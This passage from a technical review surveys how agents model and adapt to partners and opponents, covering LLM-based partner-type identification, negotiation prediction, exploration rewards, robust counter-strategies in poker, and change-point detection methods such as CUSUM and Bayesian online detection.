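The way AD's records were made is another likely cause. Each recording covers 146 games, but the standard context of 500 transitions covers only about five, and a learner improves very little in five games. Each learner also learned from all 1,024 copies of the kitchen, while a recording shows only one, so the events in it explain only a small part of the improvement. Selecting the recordings with the steepest improvement adds to the problem, because all 1,024 came from the same learner and the steepest improvements were partly luck. Imitating such data does little to teach a network to connect what its partner did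 with what it should do next.

Other memory-based agents have adapted to their partners, including MeLIBA with familiar partners and the recurrent Overcooked agents with new ones. The failure in ICRL4AHT is therefore good evidence against the methods it tested when test partners differ greatly from training partners, but weak evidence against implicit partner models in general.

### Asking a language model for the type

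AD and DPT learn only from the game they are trained on. A language model has also learned from a great deal of text about how people cooperate, bargain and compete, so it might need fewer observations of a particular partner.

*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tested this idea in Overcooked with five types of partner. One had ordinary training, and the others had received extra rewards for putting onions in pots, picking up plates, serving soup, or a combination of these. The ego agent has a stored best response to each type. For the first 20 steps of a 400-step game, it plays its response to the ordinary partner while a program measures features of the partner's behaviour, such as how long it stands near the plates. GPT-5 receives a description of these measurements, along with typical values for each type, and names the most likely type. The ego agent then plays its response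 to that type for the rest of the game.

Wallace and colleagues call this version CoLLAB. A second version, ReCoLLAB, also shows GPT-5 the five most similar examples from a store of 50 labelled records from the same kitchen. They compared both with PLASTIC, the Bayesian system of Barrett and colleagues, and with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which used the same measurements as GPT-5. The averages over three kitchens were:

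| Method | Types identified correctly | Return |
|---|---|---|
| True type known from the start | – | 216 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 157 |
| PLASTIC | 69% | 151 |
| ReCoLLAB | 88% | 150 |
| CoLLAB | 47% | 106 |
| Always the response to the ordinary partner | – | 93 |

GPT-5's general knowledge helped little on its own: with typical values but no labelled examples, it identified fewer than half of the partners, compared with 20% for guessing. With labelled examples, it was the most accurate method on average, but its return was no higher than that of logistic regression, which takes almost no compute to run. The differences in return between ReCoLLAB, PLASTIC and logistic regression are small compared with the variation between the five runs of each.

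Better identification did not always lead to better play. In the Asymmetric Advantage kitchen, ReCoLLAB identified 77% of partners and PLASTIC 69%, but ReCoLLAB scored 182 and PLASTIC 201. An agent that ignored the partner's type scored 190. In Cramped Room, ReCoLLAB was right 92% of the time but scored only 121, compared with 188 for an agent that knew the type from the start. The 20-step probe takes up 5% of the game, so the time lost to it and the wrong guesses together explain less than half of this gap. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a pair can struggle to recover from a poor start.

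In the most difficult kitchen, ReCoLLAB was barely better than chance at identifying its partner's type after a five-step probe, but almost always right after a 20-step one. Probes longer than 20 steps reduced both accuracy and returns. All these figures are for partners whose type was on the list, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle an unfamiliar type.

### Predicting unfamiliar AI agents

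*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses unfamiliar agents. In its bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money, and delay can be costly. In its negotiation game, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price, and each may not know what the item is worth to the other. The agents send written messages with their offers.

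The predictor was tested on 91 agents that students had built for a hackathon in December 2025. All of them ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but with different prompts, control code and fallback rules. For each agent, the predictor received between 0 and 16 of its earlier games. Sixteen bargaining games contain about 48 of the agent's decisions to accept or reject an offer, and sixteen negotiation games contain about 21.

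The predictor also had up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents, each a different language model with the same prompt. It treats every decision as a row in a table, with columns for the state of the game, the dialogue and the agent's identity. TabPFN, a network pre-trained to fill in missing values in tables, predicts the new decision from the labelled rows.

Shapira and colleagues added one more set of columns, taken from a small language model they call the observer. The observer read the current situation and a prompt asking what the agent would do. The researchers discarded its answer and used the numbers from its internal layers as the new columns. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B as observers. They compared the resulting predictions with those made from the same table without the observer columns, and with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the earlier games and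 predicted the decision directly.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With 16 games of bargaining, the best observer version scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 without an observer and 0.77 for Gemini. In negotiation, the corresponding scores were 0.85, 0.80 and 0.79.

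Earlier games helped much more in bargaining than in negotiation. Seeing 16 games raised the best observer version's AUC by 16 points in bargaining, from 0.67, but by only four in negotiation, from 0.81. Removing the column that identifies each agent also made more difference in bargaining. With Gemma as the observer, it lowered the AUC by five points there and by one in negotiation. The students' agents apparently responded to negotiation offers much as other agents did, so a predictor could do well in negotiation without knowing much about the individual.

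With no earlier games to use, Gemini's direct predictions in negotiation had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. The observer version scored 0.81 under the same condition because it could learn from labelled decisions by other agents. As in ReCoLLAB, the language model was useful mainly when combined with labelled examples.

The observer also helped predict the size of the next offer in bargaining. On a $10,000 split, it reduced the typical error by 14%, from $552 to $473. It did not clearly improve predictions in negotiation. Gemini's direct estimates of bargaining offers were worse than always guessing the average, even after 16 games.

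This study is the best evidence in this group that a model can transfer to new agents, because the 13 source agents differed in their language model, while the 91 test agents differed in the software around it. But all the test agents came from one event and one family of models, and the study measured only the predictions, not how much a negotiator would earn by using them.

### Simulating the opponent before replying

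Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied agents that do act on such predictions. They first tested whether a language model adapts when simply given the record of its past negotiations. Two Gemini-2.5-Flash agents, prompted to reflect on earlier rounds and improve, haggled over a price 20 times. In most pairings, the ego agent's average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

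The paper's own method adapts fictitious play to conversations. Fictitious play normally counts an opponent's past moves, but an opponent rarely writes the same message twice, so a second language model reads all earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and then plays the opponent. Before each reply, the ego agent thinks of five strategies and writes a message for each. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message and sends the one with the highest simulated reward. When the simulator is unsure, its prompt tells it to assume the best outcome for the ego agent, which encourages the ego agent to try offers whose effect it doesn't know yet.

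The quality of the replies depends on how accurate the simulated opponent is. Liu and colleagues define the simulator's error at each turn as the largest difference between the simulated and true probabilities of any set of replies. They prove that, if rewards are between 0 and 1, a strategy's simulated value differs from its true value by at most the sum of these errors over the opponent's turns.

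Their theorem also states that the best strategy against the simulator loses no more than this sum against the real opponent, but the loss can be up to twice as large. Suppose two messages are worth the same if the opponent accepts, and the real opponent accepts the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. A simulator that puts these probabilities at 49% and 51% underestimates the first and overestimates the second by 11 percentage points each. The ego agent therefore sends the second message, which is 20 points less likely to be accepted than the first.

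Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against opponents that ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and could also adapt. The agents played two games, one in which they haggled over a price and one in which they traded resources that they valued differently. Each negotiation lasted up to ten turns and added one more record of the opponent. Three models, two games and two roles per game made 12 comparisons, each averaged over ten runs.

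Simulation improved on the same model run without extra computation in all 12 cases, by between 1.9 and 30.7 on the paper's reward scale, and gained more than any other method in 11 of them. Some of its leads over other methods were small. For Qwen3 as a seller, simulation gained 18.5, while having the model rate its five messages without simulation gained 18.1. As a buyer, the same model gained 10.0 from simulation and 4.1 from rating alone. Part of the benefit therefore comes from considering several messages, whatever the opponent is like. The simulator also chose the best message more accurately as negotiations accumulated, which is direct evidence that the record helps.

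### Inferring an opponent's beliefs and using them

If a language model plays badly against an adapting opponent, it may have misjudged the opponent or failed to find the right response. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates these two possibilities in a game of hide-and-seek. Each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents are programs, some of which keep an explicit estimate of what the ego agent will do next and update it every round. For these opponents, the researchers know the exact estimate and the probability of each action.

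Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 records of up to nine rounds and asked for the opponent's current belief. The mean squared error of its answers was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 from always answering 50%. In a separate test with 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the belief and 96% of the time when it was given the true belief. In these small samples from one very simple game, GPT-5.4 could use the belief well but could not reliably work it out from nine rounds.

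An agent's payoff can rise without a good opponent model, as it did for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning on the right moves, it earned more against the most sophisticated opponent it had trained with. But its forecasts of opponents' actions had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always guessing 50%. In a game with two actions, a forecast only has to be on the correct side of 50% to produce the right move.

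Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponents' true action probabilities. It forecast well when the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings (an error of 0.012), but the error rose to 0.052 without that information. After further training in which half of the examples omitted the information, the error on new games was 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training in which every example included it. Forecasts improved for opponents that reason about how the ego agent learns, but got worse for the simplest opponent, which only tracks how often the ego agent chooses each place.

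## Acting while the model is still uncertain

An ego agent has to act long before it has a good model of the other agent. It has to decide how much payoff to give up in order to learn more, and how much to rely on what it has already learned.

### When a probe is worth its cost

Suppose a partner will serve only one of nine dishes, each equally likely, and the ego agent has to cook the right one. It can learn which dish by watching its partner in the next room, but this takes a whole episode, during which the pair serves nothing. If there is only one episode, watching doesn't help, and a guess succeeds one time in nine. Over five episodes, an agent that watches first can succeed in the other four, or 80% of the time. An agent that never watches and tries a new dish after each failure averages 33%, and one that always cooks the same dish averages 11%.

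A Bayes-optimal policy would make this trade-off exactly, but usually takes too much computation. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) describes a simpler approach for opponents that come from a known list and react only to the last m rounds. The ego agent plays m moves to which at least two remaining candidates would respond differently, rules out candidates that don't match the opponent's response, and repeats. If the candidates never randomise, each test eliminates at least one of them, so ten candidates with a memory of three rounds take at most about 30 rounds. If they do randomise, the ego agent may have to repeat the same test many times, so the paper gives a separate algorithm that guarantees half of the best possible payoff, minus a loss that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

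The opponent's short memory makes such tests safe, because a bad move stops mattering after m rounds. The tests would not be safe against an opponent that retaliates forever.

### Training an agent to probe

Reinforcement learning agents often fail to discover useful probes. A probe brings no reward by itself, and it leads to reward later only if the agent interprets the result correctly and responds well. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives its agent, PACE, an extra reward during training for gaining information.

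PACE compresses everything the ego agent has seen and done with its current partner into a vector, which its policy uses to choose actions. A second network, the identifier, uses the same vector to estimate which of the training partners it is facing. At each training step, the ego agent receives:

task payoff + c · Pr(true partner | record so far)

With 18 training partners, the probability assigned to the true partner starts at about 0.06 and approaches 1 once the record is enough to identify them. The weight c on the identification reward shrinks to zero before training ends, so the final policy probes only if this raises the task payoff. The ego agent gets no identification reward during play, because computing it requires knowing who the partner is.

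The main test used a version of Overcooked in which the ego agent prepares dishes and its partner serves them. Each partner has one favourite recipe out of nine and touches only the ingredients and dishes of that recipe. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so the ego agent has to walk around it to see what its partner is doing there. Over five episodes with each of nine new partners, PACE averaged a success rate of 0.553. Five other methods, including LIAM, scored between 0.05 and 0.11, no better than always cooking the same dish.

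Without the extra reward, PACE's success rate fell to 0.173, even though it still trained its identifier. Removing the identifier as well reduced the rate to 0.143. Agents trained without the reward stopped visiting the hidden part of the kitchen, where they could have observed their partners, so learning to recognise partners helped them little. The full version went there about once every five episodes.

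The test partners differed from the training partners in details such as how often they acted at random, but their favourites came from the same nine recipes. When Ma and colleagues kept 18 training partners but gave them only six, four or two favourite recipes, PACE's success rate fell to 0.486, 0.392 and 0.193. If the test partners' favourites are spread evenly over the nine recipes, an agent that can only cook for partners whose favourites appeared in training could reach at most 0.67, 0.44 and 0.22. The results therefore give no evidence that PACE can serve a partner whose favourite was missing from training. In 54 trials with ten human participants, PACE had a success rate of 0.504, compared with 0.074 for a version of LIAM that remembers earlier episodes.

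In Kuhn poker, a player can probe an opponent by keeping a hand going until both players show their cards. In the first ten hands against a new opponent, PACE got to see the opponent's card in about 64% of hands, compared with 60% for one of the other methods. Over 100 hands, PACE earned 0.047 per hand. The best of the other methods earned 0.027, and the best response to each opponent would have earned 0.077.

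How much probing is worthwhile depends on how long the game will last. PACE agents trained for matches of 20 hands did best over 20 hands, but over 150 hands they earned 0.046 per hand, compared with 0.053 for agents trained for 150. A designer who doesn't know how long the agent will play with each partner can't set the amount of probing exactly.

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the partner changes. The ego agent played ten episodes of Overcooked, and a different partner took over after the fifth without notice. After each episode, a simple check compared the latest score R with the best and worst scores so far, and assumed a new partner if

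R < 0.8 · best + 0.2 · worst

PACE then cleared its record and started probing again. Its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.120 and 0.116 for two other methods. Those methods did no better with partners that never changed, so the gap is weak evidence of how well each method handles a change. PACE's own drop from 0.553 with unchanging partners is more informative, but Ma and colleagues did not compare PACE with a version that keeps its old record, so it's unclear how much the check helped.

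The check is also crude. If episodes are scored only as success or failure, any failure after a success clears the record, even if the partner hasn't changed and the failure was bad luck. Before the first success, the check can't detect a change.

### Partners that respond to a probe

People adapt to the ego agent too, so a probe may change their behaviour as well as reveal it. *NestRL* prepares the ego agent for this in two stages. It first trains a set of partners with rule-based agents, so that the partners learn to adapt. It then freezes the partners' networks and trains the ego agent with them. In its cooking task, the pair had to agree on one of three recipes without communicating, and each cook had to supply one ingredient.

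The partners learned to wait until they could tell which recipe the other cook had chosen. When every partner could make every recipe, the ego agent had little to find out about its partner, and it learned to lead. It committed to a recipe first in 80% of episodes, and its partner followed in 84% of those.

When each partner could make only some of the recipes, the ego agent learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it, in effect testing what the partner could make. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the ego agent switched to another recipe in 61% of episodes. The pair usually failed after such a mismatch, succeeding in only 21% of the episodes with a switch and none of those without one.

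Even so, NestRL's overall success rate with these partners was 0.77, while the five alternatives scored between 0.28 and 0.41, with PACE at 0.38. But the alternatives had trained only with partners that never adapt, and the choice of training partners evidently mattered more than the design of the network. The researchers retrained the alternatives with adaptive partners as well, for the case where partners could make every recipe. PACE's success rate then rose from 0.56 to 0.83, about the same as NestRL's 0.82, and the version of LIAM with a longer memory rose from 0.35 to 0.92.

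In a study with 25 people, human-agent pairs delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes when the agent was NestRL and 52.0% when it was PACE. The delivery rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

### Opponents that learn from being tested

When the ego agent probes an opponent by trying out a strategy, the opponent sees it and may fix the weakness that the strategy exploits. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies an ego agent that tests strategies in practice games and then either picks one for the next game or declines to pick any. The agent succeeds if the chosen strategy still wins with at least a target probability q, and its probability of making a wrong choice must be at most ε.

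More evidence does not fully solve this problem. The first n games look the same against an opponent that never fixes its weakness and one that fixes it immediately after game n. So for every n, a safe ego agent can pick the strategy right after game n with probability at most ε. If ε is 5% and the ego agent must choose correctly at least 95% of the time when a good strategy is available, it has to spread its choice over at least 19 stopping points and select one using a random number that its opponent can't see. If the stopping point depended only on the results of the games, the opponent could calculate it and fix the weakness just in time.

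Lyu and Xu prove that the number of practice games needed is on the order of

q(1 − q) / (ε · Δ²)

where Δ is how far the strategy's initial chance of winning exceeds q. The proof assumes that a weakness, once fixed, stays fixed for as long as the ego agent keeps using the same strategy. Reducing ε from 5% to 1% makes the ego agent play five times as many games. Against an opponent known never to adapt, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the same reduction takes about 1.5 times as many. An ego agent that merely suspects its opponent of adapting has to pay the higher price even if the suspicion is wrong, and the advantage has to last long enough for all that testing.

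They also tested their method in rock-paper-scissors against a bot. The bot counts how often the player repeats a move, switches to the move that beats it, or switches to the move it beats, and then plays against the most common pattern. In each of 21 recorded matches, the ego agent took over from the human player after round 100. With 80 more rounds and a target of 55% wins, it picked a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for a standard statistical test. In most of the other replays, it picked no strategy.

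The ego agent would have done better with fewer practice rounds. With 200 available, it picked correctly in only 1.6% of replays, because the method set aside 32 rounds instead of two for its first test of a strategy, and the bot had learned the strategy by the end of that test.

### How far to trust a model

Instead of probing, some agents play a safe strategy while they are uncertain and rely on their model only later, but this caution can prevent them from learning. GSCU, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues compared with PACE, falls back on a cautious policy when it is unsure about the other agent. In Overcooked, that policy rarely produced the dish the partner wanted, so the partner stood still most of the time and GSCU had little to learn from.

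In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a cautious player can use a Nash equilibrium strategy, which guarantees the best worst-case result. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move with probability 1/3, which earns 0 on average against any opponent.

Suppose an opponent has played rock in five of ten rounds, and the ego agent estimates the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, always playing paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, provided the model is right. If the opponent switches to playing only scissors, the same strategy loses 1 a round.

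Ten rounds are also weak evidence. An opponent that plays completely at random will use at least one of its moves five or more times in about 63% of ten-round records, so the ego agent would usually infer a preference that the opponent doesn't have.

The simplest compromise is to toss a coin before each round and play either paper or the equilibrium strategy. This earns 0.125 if the model is right and loses at most 0.5. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time is better on both counts, earning 0.167 if the model is right and losing at most 0.333. The coin toss is worse because the equilibrium strategy includes scissors, the worst reply to an opponent that often plays rock. Rock at least protects the ego agent if the opponent switches to scissors.

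Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to find such compromises in general. They imagine that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the ego agent most. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes it, the game starts with a hidden random draw that decides which of the two applies, and only the opponent sees the result. The ego agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is a best response to

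p · model + (1 − p) · worst-case opponent

This is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. In the example above, the ego agent should play the equilibrium strategy if p is below 2/3, rock one third of the time and paper two thirds of the time if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and only paper if p is above 8/9. Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model.

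They tested this in two-player Texas Hold'em with eight poker programs, five of which played close to equilibrium. One of these five, CFR5, served as the standard of comparison. For each of the other seven programs, they built a model from recorded hands, usually five million of them, and calculated both an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response. Four of the results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, were:

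| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |

CFR5 averaged 56 against all eight programs, and won between 36 and 93 against the four in the table. The restricted responses won considerably more than CFR5 against their intended opponents. How well they did against the other programs varied. Against the seven programs it was not designed for, the response to S1239 averaged 52, close to CFR5's 54. The responses to A80 and A60 averaged only 11 and 7, where CFR5 averaged 58 and 51. The best responses to A60 and A80 won far more against their targets, but lost heavily against other programs.

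### Tying trust to the number of observations

A single value of p applies to the whole model, although the ego agent may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this made restricted Nash responses unreliable when data were scarce. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the responses easier to exploit and reduced their winnings against the actual opponent. For situations that had never come up, the model assumed the opponent would call.

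The source of the data also mattered. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless for this purpose because they left too many situations unexplored. The method required hands played against Probe, a program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises at random. Probe reaches every situation that the opponent allows, but it plays poorly, so an agent that copied it would probably lose money while collecting data.

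Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets a separate level of trust for each information set I. One version uses

P(I) = P_max · n / (s + n)

where n is the number of times the ego agent has seen the opponent act at I, P_max is an upper limit on trust, and s controls how quickly trust grows. At each information set, the imagined opponent follows the model with probability P(I) and otherwise plays as it likes. Where n is zero, the ego agent assumes nothing and prepares for the worst. With P_max at 1, the formula amounts to letting an adversary add s imaginary observations to the real ones at each information set. The ego agent then plays the strategy that does best against the worst such additions.

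The choice of s can greatly change how the ego agent plays. After ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, an s of 1 gives a trust of 10/11, and the ego agent plays only paper. An s of 4 gives a trust of 10/14, and the agent plays one third rock and two thirds paper. An s of 10 gives a trust of one half, and the agent plays the equilibrium strategy. Johanson and Bowling used an s of 1 in their poker experiments.

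In another version, trust rises in a straight line over the first ten observations. Data-biased responses built this way were useful with any amount of data. A hundred or a thousand hands increased winnings only slightly, but they also added little risk as long as P_max was below 1. The responses could even use hands the opponent had played against itself. A version that gave full trust after a single observation still overfitted, so inaccurate estimates, as well as missing ones, had contributed to the earlier problem.

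These experiments used a finished set of hands, each with both players' cards visible. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) applies restricted responses during play, updating the model after each hand and adjusting trust in it according to confidence. But the number of observations measures confidence well only if the opponent stays the same. If the opponent switches strategy after a thousand hands, the ego agent will trust the old model more than it did at any earlier point.

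### When an opponent model improves the score

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) tests when predicting an opponent helps. Two agents compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid, and each sees only the cells within a distance of two or five. The paper compares two versions of one agent. The first has a network that predicts where the opponent is heading and marks the likely destinations on a map. The second has the same policy network but no map. Both versions train against an opponent that goes for the nearest food.

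On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, where an even split is 3.5 each, using the prediction gained the agent an extra 0.64 pieces per game with short sight and 0.41 with long sight. Against an opponent that picks food at random, the gains were 0.31 and 0.52. Neither policy had trained against this kind of opponent, but the prediction network had seen it in its preliminary training.

The gain nearly disappeared against an opponent that follows the ego agent and takes the food nearest to it. The ego agent already knows its own position, so it learns little from predicting such an opponent's destination. On a second map with the food close together, the gain was at most 0.23 wherever the simpler agent had trained successfully. An agent that loses one piece of food on this map can quickly reach another.

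Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the predictions after training. On the scattered map, the agent trained with predictions then scored 0.47 less than the simpler agent with short sight, instead of 0.64 more, so it had been relying on them during play. Under a second training method, which often failed for the simpler agent, most of the advantage remained in many cases even without the predictions. In those cases, the opponent model helped mainly by making training more stable.

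The study used only three training runs per condition, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The prediction network also reads the ego agent's past observations, which the simpler agent does not receive, so memory may explain part of the benefit. Simpler information could sometimes replace the predictions. When both agents also had a running map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the advantage against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with long sight, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with short sight.

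## Detecting that an agent has changed type

When an agent switches type, the ego agent's earlier observations are evidence for the wrong type. The moment of the switch is the change point, and the detection delay is the number of steps from then until the ego agent detects the switch.

### Why an established belief is slow to change

The two types in the earlier example go left with probability 0.8 and 0.2, so each move changes the odds between them by a factor of 4. After 50 typical moves by the 0.8 type, 40 to the left and 10 to the right, the odds are 4³⁰ to 1 in its favour, or about a billion billion to one. If the agent then switches to the 0.2 type, its moves remove this evidence only as fast as the earlier moves built it up. The odds take about 50 more moves to return to even, and if the switch came after 500 moves, they would take about 500.

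The ego agent can avoid most of this lag by assuming that the other agent has a small probability h of switching before each move. This probability is called the hazard rate. With two types, if p is the current probability of the 0.8 type, its probability just before the next move is:

p′ = (1 − h) · p + h · (1 − p)

The ego agent then applies Bayes' rule to p′ instead of p. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, analysed this rule in terms of log odds. When the belief is close to even, each step shrinks the log odds by a factor of about 1 − 2h, so old evidence gradually fades. When the belief is strong, the log odds carried over to the next move can't exceed ln((1 − h)/h), however long the agent has behaved the same way. With a hazard rate of 1%, this limit is ln 99, or 4.6. New evidence shifts the log odds by an average of 0.83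 per move, so the ego agent returns to even odds in about six moves instead of 50.

A hazard rate also keeps a type's probability from staying at zero, because every type regains a little probability at each step. Mirsky and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which beliefs decay towards the prior over time.

The disadvantage is that the ego agent is less certain when nothing has changed. With a hazard rate of 1%, it can never be more than 99% sure of a type before it sees the next move. It is also easier to mislead. A run of three moves to the right can take the odds from their maximum of about 300 to 1 to slightly below even, and the 0.8 type makes such a run about once every 155 moves. Some longer sequences have the same effect, so false alarms are somewhat more frequent than that. With a hazard rate of 0.1%, a false alarm takes a run of five moves to the right, but the ego agent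 then needs about eight moves to notice a real switch.

This trade-off is much worse for similar types. If the two types go left with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 and the hazard rate is 1%, forgetting cancels out new evidence once the odds in favour of the true type reach only about 2.4 to 1. The ego agent's belief in the true type therefore hovers around 70%, even if the other agent never switches.

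People partly adapt their hazard rates to the true rate of change. Glaze and colleagues asked participants to judge which of two sources had produced a star on a screen. The probability that the source switched (the true hazard rate) varied between blocks of trials. For 43 of the 48 participants, a model whose hazard rate could change between blocks described their choices better than one with a single rate. The hazard rates implied by their choices rose and fell with the true ones but did not match them exactly.

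### CUSUM and the limit on detection delay

Instead of continually forgetting, the ego agent can keep its full record until a detector raises an alarm, then discard the old evidence. A standard detector is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In the form given by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, it updates a number W after each observed action a:

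W ← max( 0, W + ln( p₁(a) / p₀(a) ) )

Here p₀ is the probability of the action under the old type and p₁ its probability under the new one. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen threshold. While the old type is active, W tends to fall, but it can't go below zero. Evidence for the old type therefore can't build up and delay detection after a switch, however long the agent kept that type.

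Suppose the ego agent is watching for a switch from the 0.8 type to the 0.2 type. Each move to the right adds 1.39 to W, and each move to the left subtracts 1.39. If the alarm goes off when W has risen by the equivalent of four net moves to the right, it comes 6.1 moves after a switch on average, and false alarms come once every 560 moves. Requiring five net moves increases the delay to 7.8 moves but reduces false alarms to one every 2,265 moves.

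A classical result, which goes back to Gary Lorden's work in 1971, limits how good this trade-off can be. If γ is the average number of steps between false alarms, then as false alarms become very rare, the average delay of any detector is at least about

ln(γ) / KL

where KL is the KL divergence of the new type from the old one, the expected evidence per observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula simply: each observation after the change supplies KL units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect ln(γ) units to keep false alarms that rare. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, ln(γ) is 6.9. This gives a delay of about 8 steps for the 0.8 and 0.2 types and about 344 steps for the 0.55 and 0.45 types.

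The second number is too pessimistic, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than this. At the same rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps, an exact calculation for CUSUM gives an average delay of about 7 steps for the distinct types and about 110 for the similar ones. According to Xie and colleagues, a very slightly modified CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case average delay for any rate of false alarms, so 110 steps is close to the real limit.

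An agent that alternates between the 0.55 and 0.45 types every 50 steps will therefore usually have switched back before such a detector detects the change. Accepting one false alarm per 100 steps reduces the delay to about 36 steps, but produces one false alarm for every two real switches. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) reports the same problem in two simulated games. Its agent needed several episodes to estimate how cooperative its opponent was, and its estimates became less accurate when the opponent switched more often.

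The ego agent loses fewer points per step when it misses a switch between similar types. If it scores a point whenever it matches the other agent's move, responding to the wrong type loses it 0.6 points per step for the distinct types and 0.1 for the similar ones. But detecting a switch between the similar types takes so much longer that the agent loses more in total, about 11 points per switch compared with 4.

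CUSUM requires p₁, the behaviour after the switch. An ego agent with a type library can run a separate sum for each type the other agent might switch to. If the new type goes left with an unknown probability, the ego agent can use whichever value best fits the recent moves. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes his proof that this version still reaches the limit above when false alarms are very rare.

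### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a method that estimates how long ago the last change happened. They call this time the run length. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all after each observation:

1. For each run length, it predicts the next observation using only the data since that run began.
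2. When the observation arrives, it multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that this run length gave to the observation.
3. It assumes that each run continues with probability 1 − h and ends with probability h. A run that continues becomes one step longer, and the probability of all the runs that end goes to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

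The method predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions for all run lengths, weighting each by the probability of that run length. It therefore never has to decide for certain whether a change has occurred.

Suppose the ego agent knows only that the other agent goes left with a probability that stays fixed within a run, and considers all values equally likely at the start of each run. It sees 40 moves to the left and 10 to the right, followed by five more to the right. Those last five moves are 212 times as probable if a new run began just before them as if the old run continued. With a hazard rate of 1%, they change the odds from 99 to 1 against a switch at that point to about 2 to 1 in favour. If the ego agent had known that the probability of going left could only be 0.8 or 0.2, the same five moves would have been 1,024 times as probable after a switch, and the odds would now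 be about 10 to 1 in favour. The ego agent can therefore detect a switch without knowing the new type, but the same moves give it weaker evidence.

The number of possible run lengths grows with every step, but the method can drop the very unlikely ones to save computation. Adams and MacKay demonstrated it on measurements from a drilled well, stock market returns and the dates of coal mining disasters. They assumed the observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, which is often a bad assumption for agents. In the pursuit task, a predator that walks around a corner may go from moving east to moving north while still chasing the same prey. A detector based only on how often each action occurs could wrongly report this as a change of type.

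### Watching for errors in a learned model

*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector called DriftER that needs no list of types. The designer only has to know which features the opponent's strategy depends on, such as the players' previous actions. The ego agent first explores for a fixed number of steps to learn a model of its opponent, then calculates the best response to that model. From then on, it checks at every step whether the model's prediction was correct.

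DriftER calculates a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of its opponent model. If the upper end of the interval rises for n steps in a row, DriftER treats this as a switch by the opponent and learns a new model. As long as errors are fairly rare, each wrong prediction raises the upper end and each correct one lowers it, so in practice DriftER detects a switch after n wrong predictions in a row.

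Hernandez-Leal and colleagues proved that DriftER detects switches with probability 1 − δ if n is on the order of ln(δ)/ln(ε), where ε is the highest probability that the opponent explores or makes a mistake at any step. An unchanged opponent produces n errors in a row with probability at most εⁿ, which equals δ when n = ln(δ)/ln(ε). For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, n is 3.

However, that probability applies to a single run of three steps, and DriftER checks again at every step. An opponent that makes a mistake one time in ten would still set off a false alarm about once every 1,100 steps. The formula also doesn't limit the delay in detecting a switch. If the old model still predicts half of the opponent's moves correctly after the switch, three wrong predictions in a row take 14 steps on average, and five in a row take 62.

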